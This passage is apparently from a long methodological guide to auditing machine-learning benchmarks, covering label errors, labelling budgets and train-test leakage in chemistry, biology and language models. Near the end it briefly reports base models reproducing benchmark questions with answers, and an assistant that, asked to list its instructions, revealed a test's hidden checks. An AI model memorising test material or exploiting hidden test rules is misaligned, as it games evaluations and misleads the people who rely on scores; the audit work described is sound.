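| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% | 55% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% | 73% |
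| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.83% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 5.85% | 26% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% | 75% |

The average error rate was 3.3 per cent, and reviewers rejected about half of the flags. On a dataset like MNIST, deleting or flipping flagged labels without review would spoil far more labels than it repaired.

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet and found the ranking largely unchanged after they removed the label errors, although their paper's title refers to errors that "destabilize" benchmarks. But the ranking on the mislabelled images alone changed sharply. NASNet, a large network, fell from first against the original labels to 29th against the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. Later papers, including Larson and Leach's, cite the study as evidence that corrections can reorder leaderboards.

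The researchers then estimated how common such images would have to be for the overall order to flip. They simulated noisier test sets by removing correctly labelled images, which raises the share of mislabelled ones. On ImageNet, images with a clear and correctable error made up 2.9 per cent of the test set. When that share reached about 9 per cent, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, the smaller VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 once the share had risen by about 5 percentage points. A ranking that holds on a carefully built benchmark may therefore fail on a hospital's or factory's own records, where errors can be far more common.

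Part of the reversal may come from how the researchers chose the images. They used a ResNet-50 to find suspicious labels on ImageNet, so the corrected images are ones where that network disagreed with the label and the reviewers then rejected it. This favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second, and perhaps its relatives. The researchers also leave open why larger networks repeat more of the label errors. The networks may learn the errors in training, or their designers may have tuned them to the flawed labels.

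Confident learning also misses errors. When experts examined 1,000 ImageNet images that the method had not flagged, they found problems with 16 per cent of the labels, compared with 41 per cent of the labels it had flagged. On that basis, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that the true error rate on ImageNet was closer to 20 per cent than to 6. More than half of the problems in the unflagged group were images that fitted two categories, which are less clearly errors than a crab labelled "lobster".

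Confident learning misses many more wrong labels when the errors are systematic. Larson and Leach could measure this because their team had checked all 400,000 RVL-CDIP documents by hand and found about 10.5 per cent of the labels wrong. Confident learning found only 10.5 to 22.8 per cent of those wrong labels. RVL-CDIP has no published definitions of its categories, so the same confusions occur throughout the training and test data. For example, 31 per cent of the documents in the "letter" category do not belong there, and most of those that the reviewers could reassign are memos. A model trained on such data learns to label many memos as letters, and it does so with confidence, so the method does not flag them.

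The collection contains hundreds of placeholder pages with the words "image not available online", most of them labeled "advertisement". The test set has 54 of these pages. None is an advertisement, but all 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every one. Eleven of the 54 had other labels. A method that looks for disagreement with the model would tend to flag those 11 and pass the 43 mislabeled as "advertisement".

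If most of the errors in a class follow the same pattern, software that trains on those labels won't find them. Before relying on confident learning, an auditor can therefore read a few dozen random items from each class against a written definition. Even a random sample can miss some of the errors. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated an error rate of 8.1 per cent from 1,000 training documents per category, but the complete review of the training documents put the same kinds of error at 9.0 per cent. They suspect that reviewers who read a whole category notice more borderline cases.

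### Detecting errors from many models' answers

Another approach needs no training if many models have already been run on the benchmark. Strong models should match a correct label more often than weak ones do, so a label may be wrong if the weak models match it and the strong ones mostly don't.

Item response theory makes this precise. Psychologists developed it for school and aptitude tests, to estimate the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. In the version that Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used, the probability that a model matches the recorded answer is

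g + (u − g) / (1 + e^(−k(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and k sets how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The probability of being marked correct is g at very low ability (roughly, guessing) and u at very high ability. For a sound item u should be near 1, since a strong enough model will almost always find the answer, but it can be near 0 if the item is mislabelled.

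Land and Bikel first estimated the abilities of 114 language models, using only items on which stronger models did better. They then fitted each item with u fixed at 1 and again with u fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the curve with u = 0 fitted the models' answers better. They fixed u because a free estimate sometimes settled on a poor solution, and because most free estimates clustered at 0 or 1 and gave no useful ranking.

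They applied this method to about 19,000 items from seven benchmarks, some testing mathematics and science and others testing which of several responses people prefer. It flagged 874 items, of which 81 per cent were mislabelled or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3 per cent of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95 per cent were mislabelled. But 3 per cent of some 18,000 unflagged items is about 550, so the method missed a large share of the faulty items.

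GPT-5.4 gave the verdicts behind these percentages after weighing the judgements of several strong models. Since models both flagged the suspect labels and judged them, an error that strong models share would count as a success for the method. A simpler rule did nearly as well. When Land and Bikel ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the label, 91.5 per cent of the top 200 were mislabelled. An auditor who has the models' answers could start with this ranking.

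In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder studied MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and human judges settled the disputes. MMLU's known errors include copying mistakes, such as recording answer C where the source gives B. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49 per cent of MMLU's questions contain errors, and it produced a corrected portion called MMLU-Redux.

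According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Yue and Vance gave twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects American net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall, while the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

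Unanimous disagreement was therefore an excellent but rare sign of a wrong key. The comparison included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. An auditor who relied on this sign alone would have missed the other 51, or 60 per cent.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence about a label when the models are weak. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images, using three models. When two of them were both wrong according to the recorded answers, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 26 to 27 per cent when the researchers shuffled the pairing of items. Models make many of the same mistakes, so three matching answers are much weaker evidence than they would be if the models' errors were independent.

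Agreement among answers is a less reliable sign of correctness on harder medical questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on more than half of the questions in three medical sets, and 13.4 to 22.3 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, 79.0 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong. The models then answered again after being shown retrieved evidence against the agreed answer. In the three easier sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of the cases where it had been wrong and in 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the cases where it had been right. A second round like this helps reviewers decide which questions to check first, but it left most of the wrong answers unchanged.

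An auditor in a specialised field should first measure how often the models are right when they all agree, using items whose labels experts have confirmed. Whatever the result, replacing labels with the models' consensus would be a mistake, because the benchmark could then no longer detect errors that the models share.

The answers can expose suspicious models as well as suspicious labels. Land and Bikel found that one model, which scores preferred responses, agreed with the detected wrong labels 78 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for comparable models. On a two-answer test with 5 per cent wrong labels, that difference would raise the model's score relative to the others by 4 points (2 × 0.05 × 0.40), compared with scoring on corrected labels. The model may have trained on material that overlaps the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them, but the answers alone cannot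 show which.

### Corrections that left the order alone

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to a notice of 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the final figure, after human review, as 42 per cent. On 12 June Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

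The answer format probably explains much of this. Models must return an exact answer, often an integer, so they will almost never match a wrong key by accident. Every model therefore loses the mark on a faulty problem, and its score falls to roughly 1 − r times its accuracy on the sound problems. The order holds as long as the models that do best on the sound problems would also do best on the faulty ones if those were corrected. On a multiple-choice or two-class test, a model has a good chance of matching an incorrect label, and models can differ in how often they do.

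A medical question set gave a similar result. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to review 612 answer keys, including those for the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed and, as a control, 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly. The reviewer was given neither the models' answers nor the group a question came from, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, examined each of the 136 objections and upheld 125. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only by moving one of two tied models 0.3 points ahead of the other.

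Revising GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did change its model rankings. Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* reports flaws in as many as 5 per cent of its questions. After the revision, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top among the models compared. GSM8K also requires exact answers, so that format does not guarantee stable rankings. The rankings probably changed because GSM8K is easy for current models, whose scores cluster near the top. When only a few questions separate the best model from the worst, a 5 per cent error rate is larger than any gap between models.

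An auditor can compare the gap between two models' scores with the label error rate early in the audit. If the gap is many times the error rate, label errors almost certainly did not produce it. If the gap is smaller than the error rate, the order of the models is uncertain until someone relabels the items on which they disagree.

### One label each, or several

People who build or repair a test set usually ask several annotators to label each item and take the majority answer. The Max Planck researchers instead advise collecting a single noisy label per item, based on a theorem in *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024). The theorem shows that, for deciding which of two models is better on a two-answer test, the labelling budget is better spent on labelling more items once each.

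Suppose each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time and the budget covers 1,500 labels. With one label per item, the benchmark has 1,500 items, and the measured gap between two models is on average 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 60 per cent of the true gap. With three labels per item, it has only 500 items, but the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time, so the measured gap is 79 per cent of the true gap, 1.32 times as large as with single labels. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so using three times as many items makes the comparison √3, or 1.73, times as precise. Single labels therefore give the more reliable comparison, and they do so whatever the annotators' accuracy, because three votes can never enlarge the gap by more than a factor of 1.5.

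This argument compares approximate bounds, so Dorner and Hardt proved the result separately for large labelling budgets. For small budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and single labels did better every time. The gain can be large when there are many models to compare. With 1,500 single labels that are 75 per cent accurate, their bound guarantees a 95 per cent chance of finding the best of more than 17 models, if that model is right 85 per cent of the time and the others 75 per cent.

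Dorner and Hardt describe when the advice fails, and applied scientists will often meet those conditions. A scientist who wants to use the score itself to show that toxicity can be predicted at all needs accurate labels, because single noisy labels pull every score towards 50 per cent. The advice also assumes that the errors don't favour the worse model. In the example of models A and B, the errors favour the worse model, so more single labels would only make the wrong conclusion more certain. Extra votes help there only if the annotators err independently. If they all follow the same mistaken convention, as with letters and memos, the majority will be wrong too.

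The other condition is that unlabelled items are cheap. This is true of photographs, but a chemist may need weeks to make a new molecule and only an afternoon to test it again. By the same approximation, if annotators or assays are right 80 per cent of the time, collecting three labels per item is better than collecting one when a new item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. In much of chemistry and medicine, repeating measurements is a better use of money than obtaining new items.

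Even where one label per item is best, Dorner and Hardt advise collecting several per item for a small pilot sample. Disagreement in the pilot shows where the instructions are unclear, so the benchmark's builders can rewrite the definitions or choose better-qualified annotators before paying for the remaining labels.

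## Checking for leakage between training and test data

Correct test labels are of little use if the models saw them during training. In the invented toxicity benchmark, 40 duplicated molecules were enough to rank the neural network above a linear model that does better on new molecules. Duplicates are the simplest form of leakage and the easiest to search for. Other forms leave no copies in the data, so an auditor finds them by reading the code or by comparing the test set with the written claim.

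### Eight types of leakage

In the survey that began the Princeton count, Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the errors they found into eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | A chemist reports a model's accuracy on the molecules it trained on |
| Preprocessing before the split | A researcher copies the rare toxic molecules to balance the data and only then splits it, so copies of one molecule land in both portions |
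| Choosing features before the split | A geneticist picks the 20 genes that best separate sick from healthy people, using the test patients as well |
| Duplicates | One molecule sits in both portions under two catalogue numbers |
| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from data that include the patient's blood-pressure drugs |
| Temporal leakage | A model trains on wars up to 2015 and then "forecasts" those of 2010 |
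| Dependence between training and test items | A model trains on some tissue images of a patient, and the test contains other images of the same patient |
| Sampling bias in the test set | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

Earlier writers did not count sampling bias as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also inflates the score, through a relationship that does not hold in the target population. They give no subtypes for illegitimate features, since only someone who knows the field can judge whether a feature is legitimate. For example, the use of blood-pressure drugs is an illegitimate feature for predicting high blood pressure, because a doctor who knows that a patient takes them doesn't need the model.

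Kapoor and Narayanan used civil war prediction as their test case. Political scientists had begun to replace logistic regression with more complex models such as random forests, and several papers reported near-perfect results. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers on the subject, of which 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage. They were the only ones that claimed a clear advantage for complex models, and all had appeared in leading political science journals.

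One team had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, which let information from the test rows into training. Two other papers wrongly reused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in. The fourth used features that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the remaining paper, their lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks had helped both kinds of model, but the complex ones fitted the false patterns more easily. Political scientists had built the logistic regressions to explain past wars, not to make predictions.

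In the study's preprint from Princeton University, Kapoor and Narayanan add that nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers. They therefore ask researchers to publish a "model info sheet" that answers 21 questions about possible leaks, though they concede that nobody can check the answers without the code.

An auditor who has the code looks for every step that uses the whole dataset before the split. Another simple test is to shuffle the labels at random before the first step and run everything as published. Shuffled labels can't be predicted from the inputs, so a score clearly above chance means some step leaked test labels to the model. The test misses duplicates and features that stand in for the label, because shuffling breaks their link to the labels.

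Some of these errors have little effect. *UDSMProt*, a study of protein classification, compared features computed from a whole protein database with features computed from the training data alone. The model using the whole database always did better, but only slightly. It is worth measuring a leak's effect before discarding a result.

### How leakage reorders models

Suppose a share λ of the test items has leaked. If a model gets a fraction m of the leaked items right and a fraction g of the others, its score is

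λm + (1 − λ)g

If 35 per cent of a test's items have leaked into the training data, a model that memorises them can rank above one that is better on new cases.

| | Leaked items (35%) | Other items (65%) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising model | 98% | 85% | 89.6% |
| Better model | 90% | 87% | 88.1% |

The memorising model scores 1.5 points higher overall, although it scores 2 points lower on new items. It leads by 8 points on the leaked items, so it comes out ahead when 8λ > 2(1 − λ), where λ is the leaked share, or when more than 20 per cent of the items have leaked. A small leaked share can therefore reverse only narrow gaps.

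*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) describes a reversal of this kind among models that predict the effects of mutations. Some models used a very simple code that records which amino acid is at each position in the protein. Others used features from a protein language model, a network trained on a very large number of protein sequences. With a random split, the same position can occur in both training and test data, so a model can memorise which positions are sensitive. The simple code then often scored higher than the language model's features. When the researchers split the data so that no position occurred in both sets, the simple code's score fell to nearly zero.

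More often, leakage exaggerates a real gap between models. In *Refnd* (2026), a linear model and a small neural network predicted how strongly short proteins kill microbes. On a random split, the correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.599 for the linear model and 0.664 for the network. Controlling for leakage cut the network's lead by about two thirds, from 0.065 to 0.022.

### PDBbind and CASF

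The best-documented case in drug discovery concerns binding affinity, which is how tightly a drug molecule (the ligand) holds on to its target protein. PDBbind is a database of about 19,000 three-dimensional structures of proteins with bound ligands, each with a measured affinity. Researchers usually train on it and test on CASF-2016, a set of 285 complexes taken from the same source. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared every test complex with every training complex in three ways:

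- The TM score measures how alike the shapes of two proteins are, from 0 to 1. It finds matches that a comparison of sequences would miss. One pair of proteins shared only 53 per cent of their sequence but had a TM score of 0.93 and identical binding pockets.
- The Tanimoto score T measures how much chemical structure two ligands have in common, also from 0 to 1.
- A distance d measures how differently the two ligands sit in the pocket, after a program has laid one protein over the other.

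A training complex counted as a match for a CASF complex if their TM score was above 0.8, T + (1 − d) was above 0.8, and their affinities differed by less than a factor of ten. Nearly 600 pairs met all three conditions, involving 49 per cent of the CASF complexes.

Graber and colleagues tested how well a method could predict binding affinity by recalling training data, using a lookup method that contains no model of binding. For each test complex, it finds the five most similar training complexes and averages their affinities. These averages had a correlation (Pearson's R) of 0.716 with the measured affinities, and the typical error was 1.517 on a logarithmic scale where 1 means a factor of ten. Some published neural networks do no better. A version that compared only the ligands reached a correlation of 0.707.

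The researchers then removed the matching complexes from the training data, along with any training complex that had a nearly identical ligand and a similar affinity. This removed 711 complexes, or 4 per cent. They also thinned out groups of near-copies within the training data, which removed another 1,451. They called the result CleanSplit. The lookup method's correlation dropped to 0.653, and the ligand-only version's to 0.625.

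Most of the published models could not be retrained on CleanSplit because their developers had not released training code or had used private data, but Pafnucy and GenScore could. Pafnucy, a network from 2018, had an error of 1.046 when trained on all of PDBbind, the lowest of any model tested on the full CASF-2016 set. When it was trained on CleanSplit, its error rose to 1.484, not far from the lookup method's 1.648. The error of GenScore, a more recent network, rose much less, to 1.362. The error of GEMS, Graber and colleagues' own model, rose from 1.223 to 1.308. Removing the leak therefore moved Pafnucy from well ahead of GEMS to behind both GEMS and GenScore.

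Smaller training sets can also raise errors, so the drop in performance alone does not prove that the leak caused it. The 144 CASF complexes that never had a match in PDBbind provide a good control. On those, GEMS trained on the full database had an error of 1.483, much worse than its 1.223 on the whole test. GEMS trained on CleanSplit had a lower error on them (1.367) despite having fewer training examples.

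The new ranking is less certain than the drop in scores, for two reasons. First, CleanSplit keeps training complexes that resemble a test complex but have a very different affinity, because they teach a model that small changes can matter. The close neighbours left in the training data therefore mostly mislead a memorising model, which may push Pafnucy's score lower than a filter that ignored affinities would. Second, the researchers reworked GEMS extensively after it first did poorly on CleanSplit, but ran Pafnucy and GenScore according to the published instructions.

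CleanSplit also leaves many proteins in the training data that resemble test proteins, as long as their ligands differ enough. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) held out seven whole clusters of similar binding pockets and trained on the rest. The correlation for GEMS was 0.815 on CASF but averaged 0.470 on the unseen clusters. A variant with extra pretrained features did slightly worse on CASF (0.808) and slightly better on the unseen clusters (0.498).

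### Searching for matches

The search should begin with exact matches, after a program has put every item into a standard form, such as one spelling per molecule or text without differences in capitals and spacing. Finding no exact matches is weak evidence that there is no leakage. *LEMON-ZEST* (2026) compared 726,922 training sequences with several protein benchmarks and found no identical sequences. However, a similarity search on the same data found that about 10 per cent of the test proteins shared at least 70 per cent of their sequence with a training protein, and about 2.5 per cent shared at least 90 per cent.

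A search for near-duplicates needs to compare examples by the features that determine the label. Chemists can compare molecules by their substructures, and texts can be compared by the runs of words they share. For proteins that bind each other, the relevant feature is the surface where they touch. *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* (Bushuiev, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two complexes that a search by sequence would treat as unrelated, because their sequences are only 26.5 per cent similar, although their contact surfaces are almost the same.

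The auditor records how similar each test item is to its closest training item and plots these values. Unlike an average, the plot shows whether the test set contains a cluster of near-copies or a gradual spread of similarities. Scoring each model separately within each band of similarity shows whether a model's lead comes only from test items that closely resemble training items.

Every audit of this kind should include the lookup method because it needs no training and very little compute. It copies or averages the labels of the nearest training items. If it scores close to the models on the leaderboard, the benchmark rewards recall, and a high score is little evidence that a model has learned anything more general.

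The last step is to retrain the models without the training items that match test items and score them on the same test. Removing an equal number of random training items in a separate run shows how much of any drop comes from having less data. If retraining is impossible, the auditor can score the existing models on the test items that have no match. This is weaker evidence, because those items may be unusual and hard to predict.

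### Choosing a threshold

The results of a leakage check depend on how similar training and test examples must be to count as leakage. If the threshold is too lenient, copies of test examples stay in the training data, and if it is too strict, the auditor discards useful examples and treats ordinary knowledge as a leak.

The lookup method can help to set the similarity threshold. In the toxicity benchmark, 20 per cent of the molecules are toxic, so two molecules picked at random have the same label 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Suppose a test molecule and its nearest training molecule agree 95 per cent of the time when their similarity is above 0.9, 84 per cent between 0.7 and 0.9, 72 per cent between 0.5 and 0.7, and 68 per cent below that. Below 0.5, the neighbour's label then matches no more often than a random molecule's would, so the threshold doesn't need to be lower than 0.5.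 Someone should also look at a few dozen pairs just above and just below the chosen threshold.

Fast programs that search for near-duplicates need to be checked themselves. Bushuiev and colleagues used one that summarises each contact surface as a list of numbers. When they checked it against a slower method that aligns the surfaces, it found 97 per cent of the near-duplicates, and 99 per cent of the pairs it flagged were correct.

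Items with several parts may need a similarity threshold for each part. Li, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Leak Proof PDBBind*, reorganised the same database that Graber and colleagues cleaned, but by different rules. No training protein could share more than half its sequence with a test protein, while ligands could be up to 0.99 similar. They set the ligand limit this high to keep enough data in each portion, and because they thought a model could learn something useful from similar ligands that behave differently with different proteins. A limit of 0.99 excludes little except identical molecules, so although the split is called leak-proof, a good score on it supports a claim about new proteins but not about new chemistry.

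If no threshold is obviously right, the auditor can repeat the comparison at several. If the models stay in the same order, the choice does not matter.

### Which split supports which claim

Removing the training items that match test items and retraining the models repairs an existing test. Another option is to build a split that keeps related items on the same side from the start, where the kind of relation that matters depends on the written claim.

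| Split | What it keeps apart | Claim it supports | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Only the items themselves | The model works on more items from the same groups | Copies and close relatives land on both sides |
| Grouped | All items from one patient, hospital or cell line | It works for new patients, hospitals or cell lines | One patient may appear under two identifiers |
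| Scaffold | Molecules with the same ring system | It works for new chemical series | Two ring systems can differ by one atom |
| Sequence cluster | Proteins above a stated sequence similarity | It works for new protein families | Proteins with different sequences can have the same shape |
| Spatial | Places within a stated distance of each other | It works in regions without measurements | The distance may be too short |
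| Time-based | Items from before and after a date | It works on future cases | New items may repeat old ones |

Bushuiev and colleagues tested some of these splitting methods on protein interactions. They drew five samples of about 50,000 interactions from the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures, and held out 10 per cent of each for testing. With a random split, 86 per cent of the test interactions had a near-duplicate in training. Keeping all interactions from the same archive entry together reduced this to 65 per cent, and splitting by date reduced it to 61 per cent. Grouping proteins that shared at least 30 per cent of their sequence reduced it to 30 per cent, which is still high for a method that many researchers consider strict.

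The same study also found an easy fix for a standard dataset of protein mutations. The dataset's creators had defined groups for machine learning, such as "antibody–antigen", but developers had mostly ignored them and split the data by interaction code. As a result, 56 per cent of the test items had near-duplicates in the other portions. When the researchers split the data by the creators' groups instead, their program found no near-duplicates.

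Medical imaging needs a grouped split because one patient often contributes many images. The brain-tumour collection that Vangala and colleagues traced to its patients has about 13 images of each person. If a researcher assigns 80 per cent of the images to training at random, the chance that a test image from a patient with 13 images has none of the other 12 in training is 0.2¹², or about 4 in a billion. Even with four images per patient, it is under 1 per cent. The test would measure how well a model recognises tumours it has already seen. A grouped split that holds out a fifth of the patients avoids this, but it leaves only about 47 of the 233 people in the test, however many images they have.

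In ecology, nearby plots can leak information just as images of the same patient can. Suppose the amount of plant matter in two forest plots has a correlation of e^(−d/50), where d is the distance between them in kilometres. A rule that predicts each plot from its nearest training plot can then explain a share of the variation equal to the square of that correlation. If plots are 5 kilometres apart, a random split puts a training plot about that close to most test plots, and the rule explains 82 per cent. In a forest 100 kilometres from the nearest plot, it explains 2 per cent. A model that uses satellite data can reach the higher figure in the same way if its inputs reveal roughly where each plot is. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) tested such models with spatial validation and stated the result in their title, *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale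 ecological mapping models*. The distance between training and test areas should match the distance between the field plots and the places the finished map has to cover.

Data made up of pairs needs particular care. *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction* (Bernett, Blumenthal and List, 2024) found that models predicting whether two proteins interact reach surprisingly high accuracy on random splits, but learn only from sequence similarity and from how many partners each protein has. On data with less leakage, accuracy levels off at 0.65, according to *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau*.

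Splits by date and by protein similarity can also be combined. Li and colleagues point out that a date alone does not keep out old material, because chemists keep making new drugs for well-known proteins and testing old drugs on new proteins. *PPI2Text* (2026), which describes a model that writes descriptions of protein interactions, therefore tests on interactions first recorded after 1 May 2025 and also removes overlap with similar proteins. It counts two proteins as similar if they share more than 50 per cent of their sequence over at least 80 per cent of its length.

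### Leakage through pretraining

None of these splits accounts for data that a model was trained on before the benchmark's own training began. Many scientific models now start from a network that someone else pretrained on a huge general collection, such as most known protein sequences. That collection may well include the test proteins, but usually without their labels, so it is not obvious that the overlap does any harm.

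In *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining*, Hermann, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) tested how leakage from pretraining data affects predictions of the temperature at which a protein unfolds. They compared the usual split, which ignores the pretraining data, with one that keeps the test proteins unlike any in that data. The usual split distorted measured performance by 11.1 per cent on average. In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, Szymborski and Emad reported leakage from pretrained protein models in predicting protein interactions.

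A controlled experiment gives the clearest evidence that leakage itself raises test scores. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models*, a 2026 conference paper, describes training, validation and test sets with no detectable relationship between them. The researchers pretrained otherwise identical models with different amounts of the test data mixed into the training set. More overlap substantially improved the models' ability to detect protein domains (the functional parts of a protein) in the test set but barely changed their validation results, so a developer who watched only the validation score would not have noticed the leakage.

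The effect of leakage on benchmark scores seems to depend on the task, so it has to be measured for each one. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) reports that two methods for predicting which parts of a protein touch each other scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower on data free of pretraining overlap. The new test was also harder, so the paper treats this drop as the most that leakage could explain. *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (2025) removed every training protein that was more than 30 per cent similar to a test protein, and the benchmark scores hardly changed.

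When a benchmark leaks into a general language model's training data, the answers can leak too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are language models before the further training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models went on to produce other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, none of which were in the input. One reproduced a programming problem, including the original author's misspelling of "example". The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched.

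By this rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 85.4 per cent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 34.6 per cent of GPQA, a test of advanced science. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 per cent of HumanEval and zero per cent of the other two. The researchers then rescored the models on 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked items.

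| Base model | Average score | Average with no credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

Removing credit for leaked questions moved the best model to last place, but the new ranking is not fair either. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, ERNIE's score fell from 91.21 to 17.21 when it lost credit for its leaked questions, which made up 80.1 per cent of the set. It had therefore answered about 86 per cent of the remaining questions correctly, against 92 per cent of the leaked ones. The lower score is unfair if the model could have solved any of the leaked questions by itself. Scoring it only on the remaining questions could overstate its ability, because it may have memorised some that it never wrote out. Only new questions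 can show what it can do.

Some finished assistants also show traces of hidden test material. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but does not specify the range of each voice. When the same researchers asked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. During normal work, its output included possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

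Direct evidence of leakage is rare, and indirect evidence can mislead. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) examined 83 software benchmarks and found low average leakage, from 0.7 per cent for C and C++ to 4.8 per cent for Python. One model scored 4.9 times higher on the leaked tasks, but those may have been easier. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, tried to rule out such a difference in difficulty. They paired 100 tasks from a popular benchmark of software bugs with similar bugs from the same projects that were not in the benchmark, and asked GPT-4.1 which files the repair had changed. It succeeded on 71 per cent of the benchmark tasks and 61 per cent of the others. The 95 per cent interval for the gap ran from −3 to +23 points, so the result does not establish contamination.

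Yang and colleagues also distinguish exposure to test data during training from answers that an assistant looks up during the test and from answers that the testing software reveals. Each needs different evidence. For example, a web search log can reveal a lookup but can't show whether the model saw the test data during training.

For scientific models, *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development*, a 2026 review, advises researchers to name the pretraining data and, where they can, search it for items similar to the test items. If they cannot rule out exposure, they should be cautious in their claims about performance on new cases. Test items measured after the pretraining data were collected are safer, as long as they do not closely resemble older ones.

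### When real cases resemble the training data

Chemists often object that strict splits are unrealistic. A laboratory that has worked on one protein for years will have data on it, and its new molecules will resemble its earlier ones. Testing a model on proteins absent from its training data would then understate its usefulness to that laboratory.

The objection is right about such laboratories. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's definition, dependence between training and test items is leakage unless the scientific claim is about cases with the same dependence. In the earlier example of the memorising model, suppose that 35 per cent of the laboratory's future molecules will be close relatives of the training molecules. The benchmark score of 89.6 per cent is then a fair estimate, and the memorising model is the better choice. If only 10 per cent will be close relatives, the expected scores are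 86.3 per cent for the memorising model and 87.3 per cent for its rival, so the rival is the better choice. Exact copies are still leakage, since nobody needs a prediction for a molecule they have already measured.

The auditor can check whether the split is realistic by taking a sample of the laboratory's own recent molecules and measuring how similar each one is to its nearest neighbour in the training data, using only data that existed when the chemists made the molecule. If these molecules are as close to the training data as the test molecules are, the split is realistic. Otherwise, the auditor can group the test molecules into bands by similarity and weight each model's score in each band by the share of the laboratory's molecules that fall in that band.

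*Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* tested an intermediate case in which a laboratory has a few measurements for a new protein. After further training on 25 complexes from each unseen cluster, GEMS's average correlation rose from 0.470 to 0.537. Its predictions improved on three clusters but got worse on the other four, and the average was still far below the 0.815 on CASF.

Often nobody knows how closely future cases will resemble the training data. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HonestAffinity*, suggest publishing results on both an ordinary split and a strict one. In their tests, adding features from a protein language model to a binding-affinity predictor raised the correlation by 0.034 on CASF-2016 but lowered it by 0.024, 0.042 and 0.064 on three increasingly strict test sets from Leak Proof PDBBind. The features would help a laboratory that works on familiar proteins but hurt one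 that starts on a new protein family.

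## Checking whether models can score well without doing the task

A benchmark can produce a misleading ranking even when each patient or protein family is entirely in either the training set or the test set, because the cases may contain a cue that gives away the label. These cues usually enter during data collection. ClinTox had one because chemical structures were written differently in its two source lists.

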